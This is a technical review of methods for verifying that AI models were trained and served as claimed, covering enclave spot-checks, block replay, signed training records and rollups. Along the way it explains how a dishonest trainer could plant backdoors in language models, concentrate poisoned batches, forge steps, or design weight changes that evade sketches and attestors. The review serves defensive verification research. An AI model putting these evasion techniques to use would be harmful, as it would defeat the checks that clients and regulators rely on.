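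The thresholds come from honest trial runs on a specific combination of GPU and enclave, and a different GPU family needs new ones. The main danger for an honest trainer is a false alarm that discards the run, and Ge and colleagues aim to keep the probability of one at or below 0.1%. They tested the final settings on only one new run, a RoBERTa run that met the target by a very wide margin. GPT-2 has a smaller margin, and would miss the target if its rounding differences were 30% larger than in the trial runs.

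### What the checks cost

Ge and colleagues used one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD enclave with 64 virtual processors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa models with at most a few hundred million parameters on four language tasks. Checking 10% of the steps made private training take 4.4 to 14.9% longer than it did with no checks. Training wholly inside the enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU, an estimate they extrapolated from five timed steps. Four of the eight combinations of model and task show the pattern:

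| Model and task | Added time, 10% checked | Added time, 15% checked | Time wholly in enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium, restaurant descriptions | 4.4% | 14.2% | 8.4 × |
| GPT-2 small, text from facts | 5.6% | 11.8% | 9.2 × |
| RoBERTa large, duplicate questions | 10.8% | 26.2% | 9.0 × |
| RoBERTa base, logical inference | 14.9% | 26.3% | 8.0 × |

The overhead rises so quickly because the enclave can't keep up with the GPU. An enclave nine times slower than the GPU can recheck roughly one step in nine while the GPU trains. If it has to recheck more than that, the GPU has to wait.

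The low figures therefore depend on having enough ordinary processors for each GPU, and a cluster of thousands of GPUs would need far more enclave capacity than this test had. Supervising the language models also added little overhead because the trainer updated only small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA. The GPU must send one number per trainable weight at every step, so training all of a model's weights would create much more traffic.

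On CIFAR-10, where each check takes about 20 times as long as an ordinary step, Ge and colleagues used lower check rates. Checking 2% of steps added 13.0% overhead, and checking 5% added 30.6%. The 2% rate would catch a trainer who forges 50 steps only 64% of the time, and the 5% rate only 92%.

### The threshold of 50 forged steps

Ge and colleagues chose 50 as the number of forged steps that the enclave must be able to catch. They based this on tests of an attack in which the trainer secretly trains a second model without any privacy protection. At a limited number of steps, the trainer sends forged gradients that pull the enclave's model towards the secret one. They tried aiming the gradients at the secret model's current, nearest and final versions. They also concentrated the forged steps around the stage of training where these would have the most effect, which for the language models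 was 10 to 20% of the way through.

Forging 50 steps at ε = 2 improved accuracy or text quality by less than one point on every task except the one using shopping records, where the gain was about 2.3 points. For the language models, 50 steps is 0.33 to 0.89% of the run. Ge and colleagues conclude that forging fewer than 50 steps gains too little to be worthwhile for a trainer who wants a better model.

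The check rate follows from the spot-check formula. To catch 50 bad steps with 99% probability, the enclave needs

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.99, so p = 1 − 0.01^(1/50) ≈ 8.8%

At the 10% rate used in the tests, the enclave has a 99.5% chance of catching the trainer. The rounding budget lowers this slightly. If a GPT-2 trainer gets 9.5 steps' worth of influence through tolerated errors, only 40.5 forged steps can be rejected. The enclave then catches the trainer about 98.6% of the time and would have to check 10.7% of steps to reach 99%.

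A trainer must not be able to start over after getting caught, because at a 10% check rate, 50 forged steps escape detection about once in 194 attempts. If the enclave has suitable storage, it records the failure and does not certify later runs. But the trainer could still try again on a machine with a different enclave, so the verifier would also need to know about abandoned runs.

The threshold is empirical and covers only the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried. It also depends on the privacy setting. On CIFAR-10, 120 forged steps barely changed accuracy at ε = 2 or ε = 4 but raised it from 72.2% to 85.4% at ε = 8. A trainer who promises weaker privacy may therefore gain more accuracy from each forged step, so the threshold of 50 would need retesting for that setting.

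A bigger problem is the attacker who wants to expose someone's data and does not care about accuracy. The noise is just large enough to hide one example among a whole batch, whereas a forged gradient can depend entirely on one person. For M forged steps out of T and a dataset of n examples, Ge and colleagues estimate the worst-case increase in ε as

ε′/ε ≈ √( 1 + (M/T) × (4n² − 1) )

The paper reports that the factor can reach hundreds. For its smallest language dataset, with 18,025 examples and a run of 5,630 steps, a single forged step gives a factor of about 480, and fifty give about 3,400. An ε of 2 would become so large that the formal guarantee would be meaningless.

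Ge and colleagues reply that a trainer who wants accuracy has no reason to build the model around one person. Their measurements support this for the two attacks they tried, which guess whether a given record was in the training data. Neither attack worked measurably better on models with 40 to 60 forged steps than on honestly trained private models. On the shopping data, one attack scored 0.52 on both kinds of model, compared with 0.62 on a model trained without privacy and 0.50 for random guessing.

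This argument is a good one for a company that wants a better product, but the certificate is weaker than differential privacy itself, which holds regardless of anyone's motives. The certificate gives a regulator evidence that the trainer did not gain much by cheating, but it does not prove that the model satisfies the stated ε.

### Related designs for federated learning

*Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presented TrustFL, a design similar to GOAT from the same year. TrustFL uses enclaves to check participants who train on their own GPUs. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the mechanism. Each participant commits to its work with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets one entry be checked without opening the others. The choice of training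 data changes during the run but follows a fixed rule, so the enclave can reproduce it. TrustFL is 10 to 100 times as fast as federated learning that runs wholly inside enclaves.

Ge and colleagues note that a 2026 successor, TrustFL+, deals with rounding differences between GPUs and enclaves. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the checks by having the enclave send linear operations, mainly matrix products, back to the GPU. This makes verification more than 13 times as fast as retraining a sample of the work inside the enclave.

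### Whom the verifier still has to trust

Without these checks, the verifier has to trust the GPU's operator at every step. With them, under Ge and colleagues' settings, the operator can probably forge only a few steps and introduce only a few units of rounding error without being caught. The verifier also doesn't need to trust the GPU's manufacturer, because the enclave checks the gradients regardless of which chip produced them. This makes the method useful for older GPUs, which have no enclaves of their own. The verifier needs little trust in whoever sets the tolerances, since it can calculate the rounding budget from the settings and refuse a certificate if the budget is too large.

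The verifier must still trust the processor's manufacturer entirely, Intel in GOAT's case and AMD in Ge and colleagues' tests, because the enclave updates the weights, chooses the steps to check and signs the result. The trainer may also own the server and keep it in their own building, where stealing its signing key would let them certify a model trained without noise.

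## Recording a run now and replaying it in an enclave later: AFTUNE

GOAT's enclave works while the GPU trains, so it has to keep up with it. AFTUNE, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, uses an enclave only after the run. The GPU saves a detailed record as it trains, and the client can later pick parts of it for an enclave to replay.

The client here pays a company to fine-tune a proprietary model, a service OpenAI offers for its GPT models. They supply the data and settings but never see the weights, so they can't replay the run themselves and are easy to cheat. A client who paid for three passes over 100,000 examples might get one pass over 50,000, and the model could still look fine in a quick test. The trainer could start from a cheaper base model, or an employee could add examples that plant a backdoor and delete them afterwards. Even an honest trainer can't prove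 its honesty without revealing the weights.

### Cutting the run into blocks

A language model is a stack of layers. In each training step, the examples pass up through the stack as arrays of numbers called activations, and gradients pass back down.

AFTUNE treats the run as a grid, with layers along one side and steps along the other, and cuts the grid into blocks. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 main layers. In the tests it trained on 2,048 examples in batches of 16, which makes 128 steps. Blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps give a grid of 8 × 16, or 128 blocks. (The layers that read and produce text add a few more.)

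The trainer records only what crosses the edges of a block:

- **Between layers, at every step:** the activations going up and the gradients coming down.
- **Between groups of steps:** the weights and optimizer state of the block's layers.

Anyone who has the block's starting weights, the activations that enter from below and the gradients that enter from above can recompute everything else inside the block.

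The GPU hashes each array in parallel chunks, as described earlier, and the trainer sends the hashes to the client but keeps the arrays in its own storage. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the trainer needs to store and hash it only once. In the Llama example, the trainer stores and hashes 9 edges per step instead of 16.

### Replaying a block

A check then goes like this:

1. The client verifies the quote of an enclave on the trainer's premises and tells it which block to check.
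2. The enclave loads the saved arrays for that block and compares their hashes with the ones the trainer committed to.
3. It recomputes the activations, gradients and weight updates for those layers and steps.
4. It compares the results with the saved ones and returns only a pass or a fail, so the client learns nothing about the weights.

As with other spot-checks, the client should wait to start checking until the trainer has committed to the whole run. Here the trainer can also see when the enclave runs, so early checks might reveal which blocks the client tends to pick. The client needs a rule for files that the trainer claims to have lost. *ReplayAudit*, which has an auditor replay similar records without an enclave, treats a missing file as a failed check.

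Saving the weights at every block edge would take a lot of space, so by default the trainer saves them only at every eighth one. To check a block in between, the trainer's GPUs retrain from the last saved checkpoint and send the resulting weights to the enclave. The hash matches only if these are identical to the originals bit for bit, so the trainer has to use GPU software that gives identical results on every run. This can slow training. On a 7-billion-parameter model, *ReplayAudit*'s exact recording added 13.4% to training time for texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% for texts of 2,048, almost all of it from the repeatable GPU software. AFTUNE puts layers that have no repeatable version in blocks of their own and saves their weights at every edge.

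The enclave's replay cannot match the recorded run exactly because it runs on an ordinary processor, so AFTUNE allows a numerical tolerance in step 4. Longer blocks need a looser tolerance because rounding errors build up during the replay. In the tests, the smallest change to the weights that planted a backdoor was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But those attacks made the whole change at once, and AFTUNE does not keep a running total, as Ge and colleagues' ledger does, to catch a trainer who spreads the change over many blocks.

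### How the blocks add up to a run

Hashes made by the party under suspicion are still useful because the hashes of values shared by neighbouring blocks must match. A block's input activations are the output of the block below, its incoming gradients come from the block above, and its starting weights come from the block before it in time.

The trainer can't adjust the starting point of this chain to suit a particular job, because the trainer has to publish a hash of the base model before any client signs a contract, and the client can hash their own examples and labels. If every block passes, each group of steps produced the right weights to within the tolerance, starting from the base weights and the client's data and ending with the final model.

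Suppose the trainer skipped most of the work and invented the final weights. The record starts from true values and ends with false ones, so at least one block must have true inputs and a false output. That block will fail if the client picks it. The trainer can choose where in the grid to put the false step but cannot move it after sending the hashes.

If the client misses the bad block, though, the honestly computed blocks that build on it will pass.

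The chain also doesn't cover the base model's history. The published hash shows that the run started from particular weights, but a backdoor already in those weights would carry over to every client's model.

### What the record costs

The tests used NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and an Intel processor whose enclave had 16 GB of memory, the most the platform allowed. The enclave has to hold a whole block at once, so its memory limits block size. An enclave that checked all the layers of a step together would have run out of memory on both language models.

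| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Added training time | Records per 2,048 examples | Enclave time per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
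| ViT-Large (images) | 8 × 4 | 71% | 6.5 GB | 9 s |
| ViT-Large (images) | 16 × 16 | 26% | 2.3 GB | 22 s |

Hashing accounts for most of the added time because the GPU has to stop training while it hashes. Larger blocks leave fewer edges to hash and store, but each block takes longer to replay.

The storage seems to me the bigger obstacle. It comes to

(checkpoints saved) × (weights + optimizer state) + (layer edges) × (steps) × (activations + gradients)

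In the Llama test with 4 × 8 blocks, the trainer saved two checkpoints of about 16 GB each, so more than 100 of the 146 GB were activations and gradients. Saving the weights less often would hardly reduce the total. At the same rate, the three passes over 100,000 examples that the client ordered would produce about 21 TB of records, which the trainer would have to keep until the client finished checking.

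These figures are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, the Llama overhead rose from 21% to 33%, the records grew from 146 to 207 GB, and the enclave's time per block rose from 48 to 83 seconds. Training only small add-on matrices with LoRA reduced the overhead to 16 or 17% but still produced about 115 GB of records, because the activations and gradients stay the same size.

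One enclave would take about 1.7 hours to replay every block of the Llama run, which took 76 seconds on the GPU. Checking a tenth of them would take about 10 minutes. Blocks don't depend on each other during the replay, so several enclaves can share the work.

Training wholly inside the enclave was feasible only for ViT-Large, the smallest model, and took 211 seconds instead of 6.8, an overhead of about 3,000%. But this enclave was on a CPU, and some newer GPUs have enclaves too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured an overhead of 10 to 13% for training on eight B200 GPUs in enclave mode. (They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.) That is no more than AFTUNE's overhead, and it doesn't involve terabytes of activations. AFTUNE's main advantage is that it also works on GPUs and other chips without enclaves.

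### Checking ten blocks in a thousand

*Trusting What You Cannot See* gives an example of a run with 1,000 blocks, of which the trainer altered 100. A client who checks ten at random catches the trainer with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the trainer altered only one of the 1,000 blocks, the same ten checks would have a 1% chance of catching it. To raise that chance to 90%, the client would have to check 900 blocks, which would take one enclave about 12 hours at 48 seconds per block.

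An attacker can insert a backdoor by altering very few blocks. The tests included two published attacks that edit four neighbouring layers of Llama, and with two layers per block, each attack altered only two blocks. Checking either block in the enclave would easily reveal the change, but a random check of ten blocks in a thousand would include at least one of them only 2% of the time. AFTUNE has nothing like GOAT's clipping to force the attacker to spread the change over more blocks.

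Smaller blocks make detection more likely when an attack covers many layers. If the trainer replaces the whole model at a single step and the client checks 20% of the blocks, the reported chance of detection is 87.3% with four layers per block and 98.0% with two.

### Are the input blocks enough against poisoned data?

A client worried about backdoors could save work by checking only the input blocks, the bottom row of the grid, where the examples enter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* claims that this is enough to check for poisoned data. In its scenario, an attacker uses 1,401 poisoned examples. A block of four steps covers 64 examples, so the poison affects at least 22 input blocks. Checking 10% of the input blocks then catches it with probability 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%.

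The paper's 97.8% detection rate for poisoned data is also less impressive than it looks. It is reported for checking 10% of blocks, all of them input blocks, when a tenth of Llama's 2,048 examples are poisoned. With eight steps per block, the poisoned examples can fit into two input blocks, so checking 10% of the input blocks would catch them only 19% of the time. The reported rate fits the formula if the 10% is a share of all the blocks in the grid, which is enough to check about 85% of the input blocks.

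A more basic problem with the claim is that the trainer can also cheat in the higher layers. An input block covers only the lowest layers and takes the gradients from the layers above as given. The trainer could run the client's real examples through the lowest layers, record the results honestly, and then compute false gradients at the top of the model, where the labels enter. The input block would pass verification, because its computations on the false gradients were correct, and the model would still learn the backdoor.

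AFTUNE relies on the trainer not knowing which blocks the client will favour, which is a weak defence if clients follow published advice to favour the input blocks. Picking groups of steps at random and checking every layer block in each would be safer. In the Llama example with four layers per block, this takes eight times as many checks as the input blocks alone, but it catches false gradients in any layer block of the groups checked.

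### Connecting the model to its answers

A client who never receives the weights also needs to know that the trainer is serving the model it trained. AFTUNE therefore treats each answer as a one-step run. The trainer records the activations between layer blocks, and an enclave can later recompute some of them using the weights from the training record. Recording the activations made answers 4 to 15% slower on the two language models and took at most about 4 MB of storage per request.

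Checking answers requires more precise numbers than training does. With the 16-bit format common in AI, rounding errors in the activations were about as large as the changes an attacker needed to alter an answer, so no tolerance could reliably separate them. The paper recommends using at least 32-bit numbers for this.

### Whom the client still has to trust

AFTUNE relies on an enclave in the trainer's own building instead of on the trainer's claims. It treats attacks on enclaves as out of scope and acknowledges that a compromised enclave would undermine its guarantees.

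AFTUNE's enclave does less than GOAT's, which keeps the weights throughout the run. AFTUNE's enclave has to be secure only when the client uses it, so the client can insist on a machine with the latest patches, even when checking an old run. The records could also support a second check if the enclave later turned out to be broken.

If the client could replay the same records on a machine they trusted, they would no longer need to trust the enclave or its signing key. They could also use a GPU, which would make it practical to replay the whole run instead of a sample. With the same type of GPU and software as the trainer's, they could require results to match bit for bit instead of within a tolerance. *ReplayAudit* reproduced all 2,100 steps it tried this way, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the trainer falsified three steps of a 100-step run that took 363 seconds. The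 auditor drew ten steps at random, found a false report on its eighth check, and stopped after about 145 seconds.

But the trainer would have to release the weights, which AFTUNE's enclave is meant to prevent. Handing over single blocks would not protect the weights for long, because each block in the Llama example contains an eighth of the main layers, and ten random blocks would on average reveal about three quarters of those layers. An outside auditor could do the replay instead, if the client trusted them to report honestly and the trainer trusted them to keep the weights secret.

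## A signed record of every update with rare replays: Training Witnesses

AFTUNE's trainer has to store a huge volume of activations in case the client wants to check them later. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma released in September 2026, checks updates during the run instead. A program on the trainer's machine writes a short signed record of every update and replays about one update in a hundred on the trainer's own GPUs. The trainer has to keep only these records.

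Liu and Sharma built the system for pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They want researchers to be able to trust each other's results without repeating expensive runs, and they have set up a public leaderboard that trainers can stream their records to.

### The parties

The trainer runs the training and may cheat. The prover host, ordinary software that coordinates the recording, runs alongside the training program. The verifier doesn't trust the host either, since it may be working with the trainer. The verifier does have to trust the attestor, a small program inside the prover that decides which updates to check and signs the records. The verifier has the starting weights and optimizer state, and reads the record without repeating any training.

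Before the run starts, the attestor signs a first entry containing a one-time random number, a hash of the starting state and a hash of the update program. This program is the compiled code that PyTorch or JAX, the two main training libraries, can export for a single update. Its only inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The system also measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain a hidden dataset.

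The trainer can keep the update program secret and publish only its hash. The verifier then learns that the same program ran throughout, but not what it did.

### One update from start to finish

1. The system records a fingerprint of the current weights, a fingerprint of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. The GPU runs the update, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
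3. The attestor hashes these entries together with the previous record and a secret, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, it checks the update.
4. For a check, the prover restores the old state and runs the declared program on the declared batch. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
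5. The attestor signs the record, which includes a hash of the one before. It then replaces its signing key with a new one computed from a hash of the old one.

This last step is called ratcheting. Someone who steals the current key cannot work backwards to forge earlier records, but they can compute every later key. When the trainer wants to release a checkpoint, the record also includes a hash of all the checkpoint's weights.

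Liu and Sharma call the fingerprint of the weights a sketch. To make it, the system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q, whose columns are random orthonormal vectors (vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another). The system then hashes the product θQ, which is much smaller than θ. GPUs multiply matrices quickly, so the system can do this at every update.

The optimizer state gets a different fingerprint, a sum with secret random multipliers. One round misses a difference with probability at most 1/2, so 20 rounds would miss it with probability at most about one in a million.

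### Why a hidden change must touch many weights

Each column of Q produces a weighted sum of all the weights in a row of the matrix. Take a row of three weights and a single column, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). If a cheating trainer raises the first weight by 0.3, the sum rises by 0.1 and the sketch changes. To hide the change, the trainer has to alter another weight, for instance by lowering the second one by 0.15.

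With more columns, a hidden change must keep more sums the same. If Q has l columns and the trainer changes only l weights in a row, there are as many equations as unknowns, and for random columns the only solution is to change nothing. A hidden change must therefore change at least l + 1 weights in any row it alters. If Q has 1% as many columns as the row has weights, a row of 4,096 weights has 41 sums, so a hidden change must alter at least 42 weights.

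This matters because a check compares one randomly chosen weight as well as the sketch. The more weights the trainer changes, the more likely the check is to pick one of them.

### The two theorems

The completeness theorem states that the verifier always accepts an honest run:

Pr[accept | every update is valid and the model is in the record] = 1

The soundness theorem limits a cheater's chances. Let p be the share of updates checked, W the number of weights in the model, and g the fewest weights that a hidden change can touch. Ignoring the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography,

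Pr[accept | at least k updates are invalid] ≤ (1 − p × g/W)ᵏ

The second part of the theorem covers a trainer who runs every update honestly and then releases a different model. The verifier accepts this with negligible probability, because the hash of the released weights will not match.

The bound on invalid updates is very weak in the worst case. For a model with 2.02 billion weights and a hidden change to 42 of them, a 1% check rate guarantees only about a one in 5 billion chance of catching each bad update. The usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, applies when a check is sure to expose a bad update. That should hold for most data cheating, since training on undeclared text usually alters the optimizer's running averages, and the check compares all of those. The bound is weak when a trainer edits a few weights directly and leaves the optimizer state as it should be. The replay already computes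 all the weights, so comparing them all during a check would close this gap.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic and an attestor that stops anyone from changing the weights between one update and the next.

### Searching the record for a document

A verifier can ask whether the trainer used a particular passage (an inclusion query) or left it out (an exclusion query). For this, the record contains a quick hash of every stretch of L consecutive tokens, in addition to a secure hash of the whole batch. Each token has a number t, and the quick hash is

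H = t₁aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime

For example, take the tokens 5, 2, 7, 4 with L = 3, a = 10 and the prime 97. The first stretch gives 527, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97, and the second gives 274, which leaves 80. The computer only has to drop the 5 and append the 4 to get from the first stretch to the second.

A verifier can tell whether the trainer declared a passage by checking the record for its hashes. The random checks make it less likely that the trainer secretly used a passage it didn't declare. When the verifier has both the training data and the model, Liu and Sharma aim to catch false claims that data was used as well as false claims that it wasn't. When the verifier has only the final weights, they aim to catch only the use of undeclared data.

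The search finds only exact matches. A trainer can paraphrase or translate a benchmark's questions, train openly on the new versions, and still pass an exclusion query for the originals.

### Time and memory

The largest test trained a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two NVIDIA H100 GPUs. With 1% of updates checked, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The measurements cover 100 million tokens of training, while a model of this size would normally get roughly 40 billion.

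Keeping the old weights and optimizer state on the GPU after every update, in case of a replay, would take much more memory, so the system copies the optimizer state to the computer's ordinary memory while the GPU is working and recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. It could also copy the state less often and replay from the last copy. If copying takes as long as replaying one update, and 1% of updates are checked, copying about every 14 updates adds the least time.

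The overhead is lowest when several GPUs share a model, because the copying can happen while they wait for data from each other. The verifier needs only one processor core and the same amount of memory however long the record is.

### Attempts to get around the sketch

The sketch caught random changes across a 100-million-parameter model almost every time. But the columns of Q are in the record, so an attacker can design changes around them. Liu and Sharma tried this by optimizing a model to behave differently on one set of short texts and normally on another while keeping the sketch the same. They also removed the part of each change Δ that the sketch could see:

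Δ_hidden = Δ(I − QQᵀ)

The sketch still detected every altered model in the reported tests. This is surprising because in exact arithmetic Δ_hidden × Q is zero, so the sketch would not change. Rounding errors probably revealed the changes, since the test counted a difference of about one part in 100,000 as a detection. An attacker who calculated more precisely might produce a smaller difference. If Q has 1% as many columns as each row has weights, the sketch does not register changes in 99% of the possible directions, so a harmful change could well fit among them.

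The hash of the released weights is a much better defence than the sketch against changes made to a model after training. An attack like this one during training would probably change nearly every weight, in which case comparing a single weight would expose it. A hidden change to only a few rows would be harder to catch, and these tests provide little evidence about whether such a change could do serious harm.

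### What a 1% check rate catches

Liu and Sharma tested detection by substituting, adding and removing training sequences while checking 1% of updates. The measured detection rates closely matched the theory, and Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for any amount of poisoning that earlier research found effective. However, they spread the altered sequences evenly over the run.

A common benchmark for effective poisoning comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training tokens. If each document falls in a different update, a 1% check rate catches the trainer with probability

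1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Those experiments simulate an outsider who plants documents on the web and cannot choose when the model will read them. A dishonest trainer can put all the poisoned documents in a few updates. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on batches of only poisoned text. After four batches, or about 4,000 poisoned sequences, a trigger phrase reliably made the model switch from English to German. Planting that many sequences would be hard for an outsider but easy for the trainer.

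| Updates with undeclared data | Chance of detection at a 1% check rate | Check rate needed for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 92% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 21% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 44% |

Later clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, but the trainer can plant it near the end of the run. Five poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones left the model's scores on standard benchmarks almost unchanged.

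Liu and Sharma argue that a trainer would need about 100 full runs to get a false run past a verifier who checks 1% of updates. This doesn't follow from the formula. A trainer who cheats in 250 updates would succeed about once in 12 runs, and one who cheats in 10 updates would succeed about nine times out of ten. Their rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure is a better defence, if the verifier can enforce it.

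### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, check a run without any trusted program on the trainer's machine. Their method relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just read. For a piece of text d, they measure

M(d) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss is the model's prediction error. If the trainer really used d, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model read it. Testing 1% of the training data this way takes about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run.

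In experiments on GPT-2, the method exposed invented checkpoints and trainers who skipped some of the data they claimed to have used. It works poorly for undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Adding 5% computer code to the data for one segment of the run did make the weights move suspiciously far, and retraining the segment confirmed the cheating. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions escape detection, including those that plant backdoors.

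Training Witnesses has a clear advantage here because a replay can reveal undeclared data without the verifier knowing what that data is, but the verifier has to trust the attestor. Choi and colleagues' verifier doesn't need that trust, but it does need to see the trainer's data, weights and code.

### How safe is the attestor?

The verifier only reads the attestor's signed statement that the replay results matched and never repeats a replay itself. Anyone who can forge the attestor's signature can therefore invent a whole run in which every check appears to pass.

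Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographically secure attestor, such as one running in a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a succinct proof that a program ran correctly. The fast version they tested instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides the keys in deliberately confusing code in the hope that someone who can watch every step of the program still cannot extract them. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate, copy or alter this program without spoiling the record.

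White-box signing programs have a poor security record. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 contest to hide the key of a widely used signature method, in which attackers broke each of the 97 entries within 35 hours. In a later edition, the WhibOx contest (2024), the winning attackers broke 46 entries for a prize of $600. Contestants had to publish their source code, so the attestor may be harder to break, but a company with a valuable model to misrepresent would have far more than $600 to spend.

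Liu and Sharma tested the program by giving an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false record, and the agent failed. They don't claim that the program is fully secure, and one failed attempt by one agent is weak evidence that it is.

The trainer may not even need the key. The attestor sometimes has to call Python functions in the same process as the trainer's code. The system checks these functions for tampering, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort. They also assume the trainer has only an ordinary user's privileges, but a trainer who owns the server controls its operating system and GPU drivers, and could use them to feed the attestor false results.

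Copying the attestor would be just as useful to a cheater. Right after the GPU finishes an update, the attestor decides whether to check it. With a working copy, the trainer could try a dishonest update, see whether the copy picks it for a check, and redo it honestly if so. The full design of *ReplayAudit* avoids this problem because its public randomness beacon doesn't depend on a secret in the trainer's machine.

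### Replacing it with a zkVM or an enclave

Liu and Sharma did not test either of these replacements, so what follows is analysis and not a result of their paper.

A zkVM would stop the trainer from altering the attestor's program, but it wouldn't hide the program's secrets, because the trainer would run it. The trainer could work out which updates the attestor was going to check and adjust a batch until its update wouldn't be checked. To prevent this, the random numbers would have to come from outside, for example from the verifier after each record arrives. The proof would also cover only what runs inside the zkVM. If the replays stayed on an ordinary GPU, the trainer could still lie about their results, and moving them into the zkVM would again require the enormous amount of computation needed to prove training steps.

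An enclave would protect the attestor's code and keys, even from the operating system. The verifier could check from an attestation quote that the right program was running. That program could be public, so experts could look for mistakes in it, whereas the white-box version depends on being hard to read. If the enclave kept its keys only in protected memory, the trainer could not copy the attestor to find out which updates it would check. Hashing and signing take little compute, so an ordinary processor's enclave could probably keep up.

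But an enclave on the processor cannot verify that the results reported by an unprotected GPU are genuine. The enclave could redo the sampled updates, as GOAT's does. If it checked 1% of updates, it could keep up even if it were nearly 100 times slower than the GPU, but it would need a tolerance for rounding differences and enough memory for a full update. Alternatively, using a GPU with its own enclave could keep the whole training run inside attested hardware, which would make the random replays much less important.

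In either case, the verifier would no longer have to trust that the trainer can't decipher the attestor's code, but would instead have to trust the chip manufacturer's keys, firmware and security updates. Someone with a stolen hardware key could invent the same records as someone with a stolen white-box key.

A trainer willing to publish everything doesn't need an attestor. Donaghy and colleagues released the full dataset for OPEN-1B and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step. Their approach causes a much larger slowdown than Witnesses does and keeps nothing about the model or its data secret.

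## Enclave signatures backed by occasional zero-knowledge proofs: Optimistic TEE-Rollups

Even when the attestor runs in an enclave, anyone who steals the hardware key can deceive the verifier. One remedy is to accept the enclave's signature at first but occasionally demand a succinct proof, which a thief could not produce for a false result. The clearest statement of this idea is Optimistic TEE-Rollups, which Chan and colleagues at DGrid AI proposed in December 2025. It covers inference (running a finished model to answer queries), not training, and they tested it only in simulation.

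A rollup runs computations off a blockchain and posts the results to it. In Optimistic TEE-Rollups, strangers rent out GPUs to run AI models, and an operator might charge for a large model while running a small one. Chan and colleagues put the cost of a million tokens at $0.90 for a model with 70 billion parameters and $0.10 for one with 8 billion.

### Quote, dispute and random proof

The user encrypts a query with the enclave's public key. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and produces a quote whose message field contains a hash of the query, a hash of the answer and a one-time number. The operator publishes the answer with the quote. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, checks that the enclave's measurement is on the list of approved programs for that model. The user gets this provisional answer in about half a second.

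Chan and colleagues treat the measurement as evidence of which model ran. The quote doesn't list the weights, so this works only if the measured program contains them or checks their hash before using them.

Watchers can then dispute the answer until a deadline. A watcher who gets a different result posts a deposit to start a dispute. The two sides compare their calculations layer by layer to find the first layer where they differ, then narrow the disagreement within that layer to a single operation. The contract computes that operation to decide who is right.

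In the last tier, the contract draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each batch of answers. If the number is below ρ, typically 0.01, the contract picks one answer from the batch and the operator has to prove that the model gives that answer. An operator whose proof fails loses a deposit. As published, the algorithm opens the dispute period only for batches not selected for a proof, so proving one answer would prevent disputes over all the others in its batch. This looks like an oversight and would be easy to fix.

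Producing the proof is harder than it looks in the algorithm. The operator can't read the encrypted query, so the enclave would have to produce the proof. Rounding is also a problem. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that earlier proof systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran. An honest operator could fail for this reason alone. *AZR* (Virani, 2026), a follow-up design, avoids this by requiring every operator to use the same 16-bit fixed-point format.

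### Do the speed claims hold up?

Chan and colleagues give the average cost of an answer as

cost = cost in the enclave + ρ × cost of a proof

With ρ at 0.01, "Optimistic TEE-Rollups" claims 99% of the throughput of an ordinary centralized service, a price of $0.07 per query, and a 1,400-fold speed-up over systems that prove every answer. The speed-up comes from comparing an average of 0.8 seconds with the more than 1,200 seconds needed to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model.

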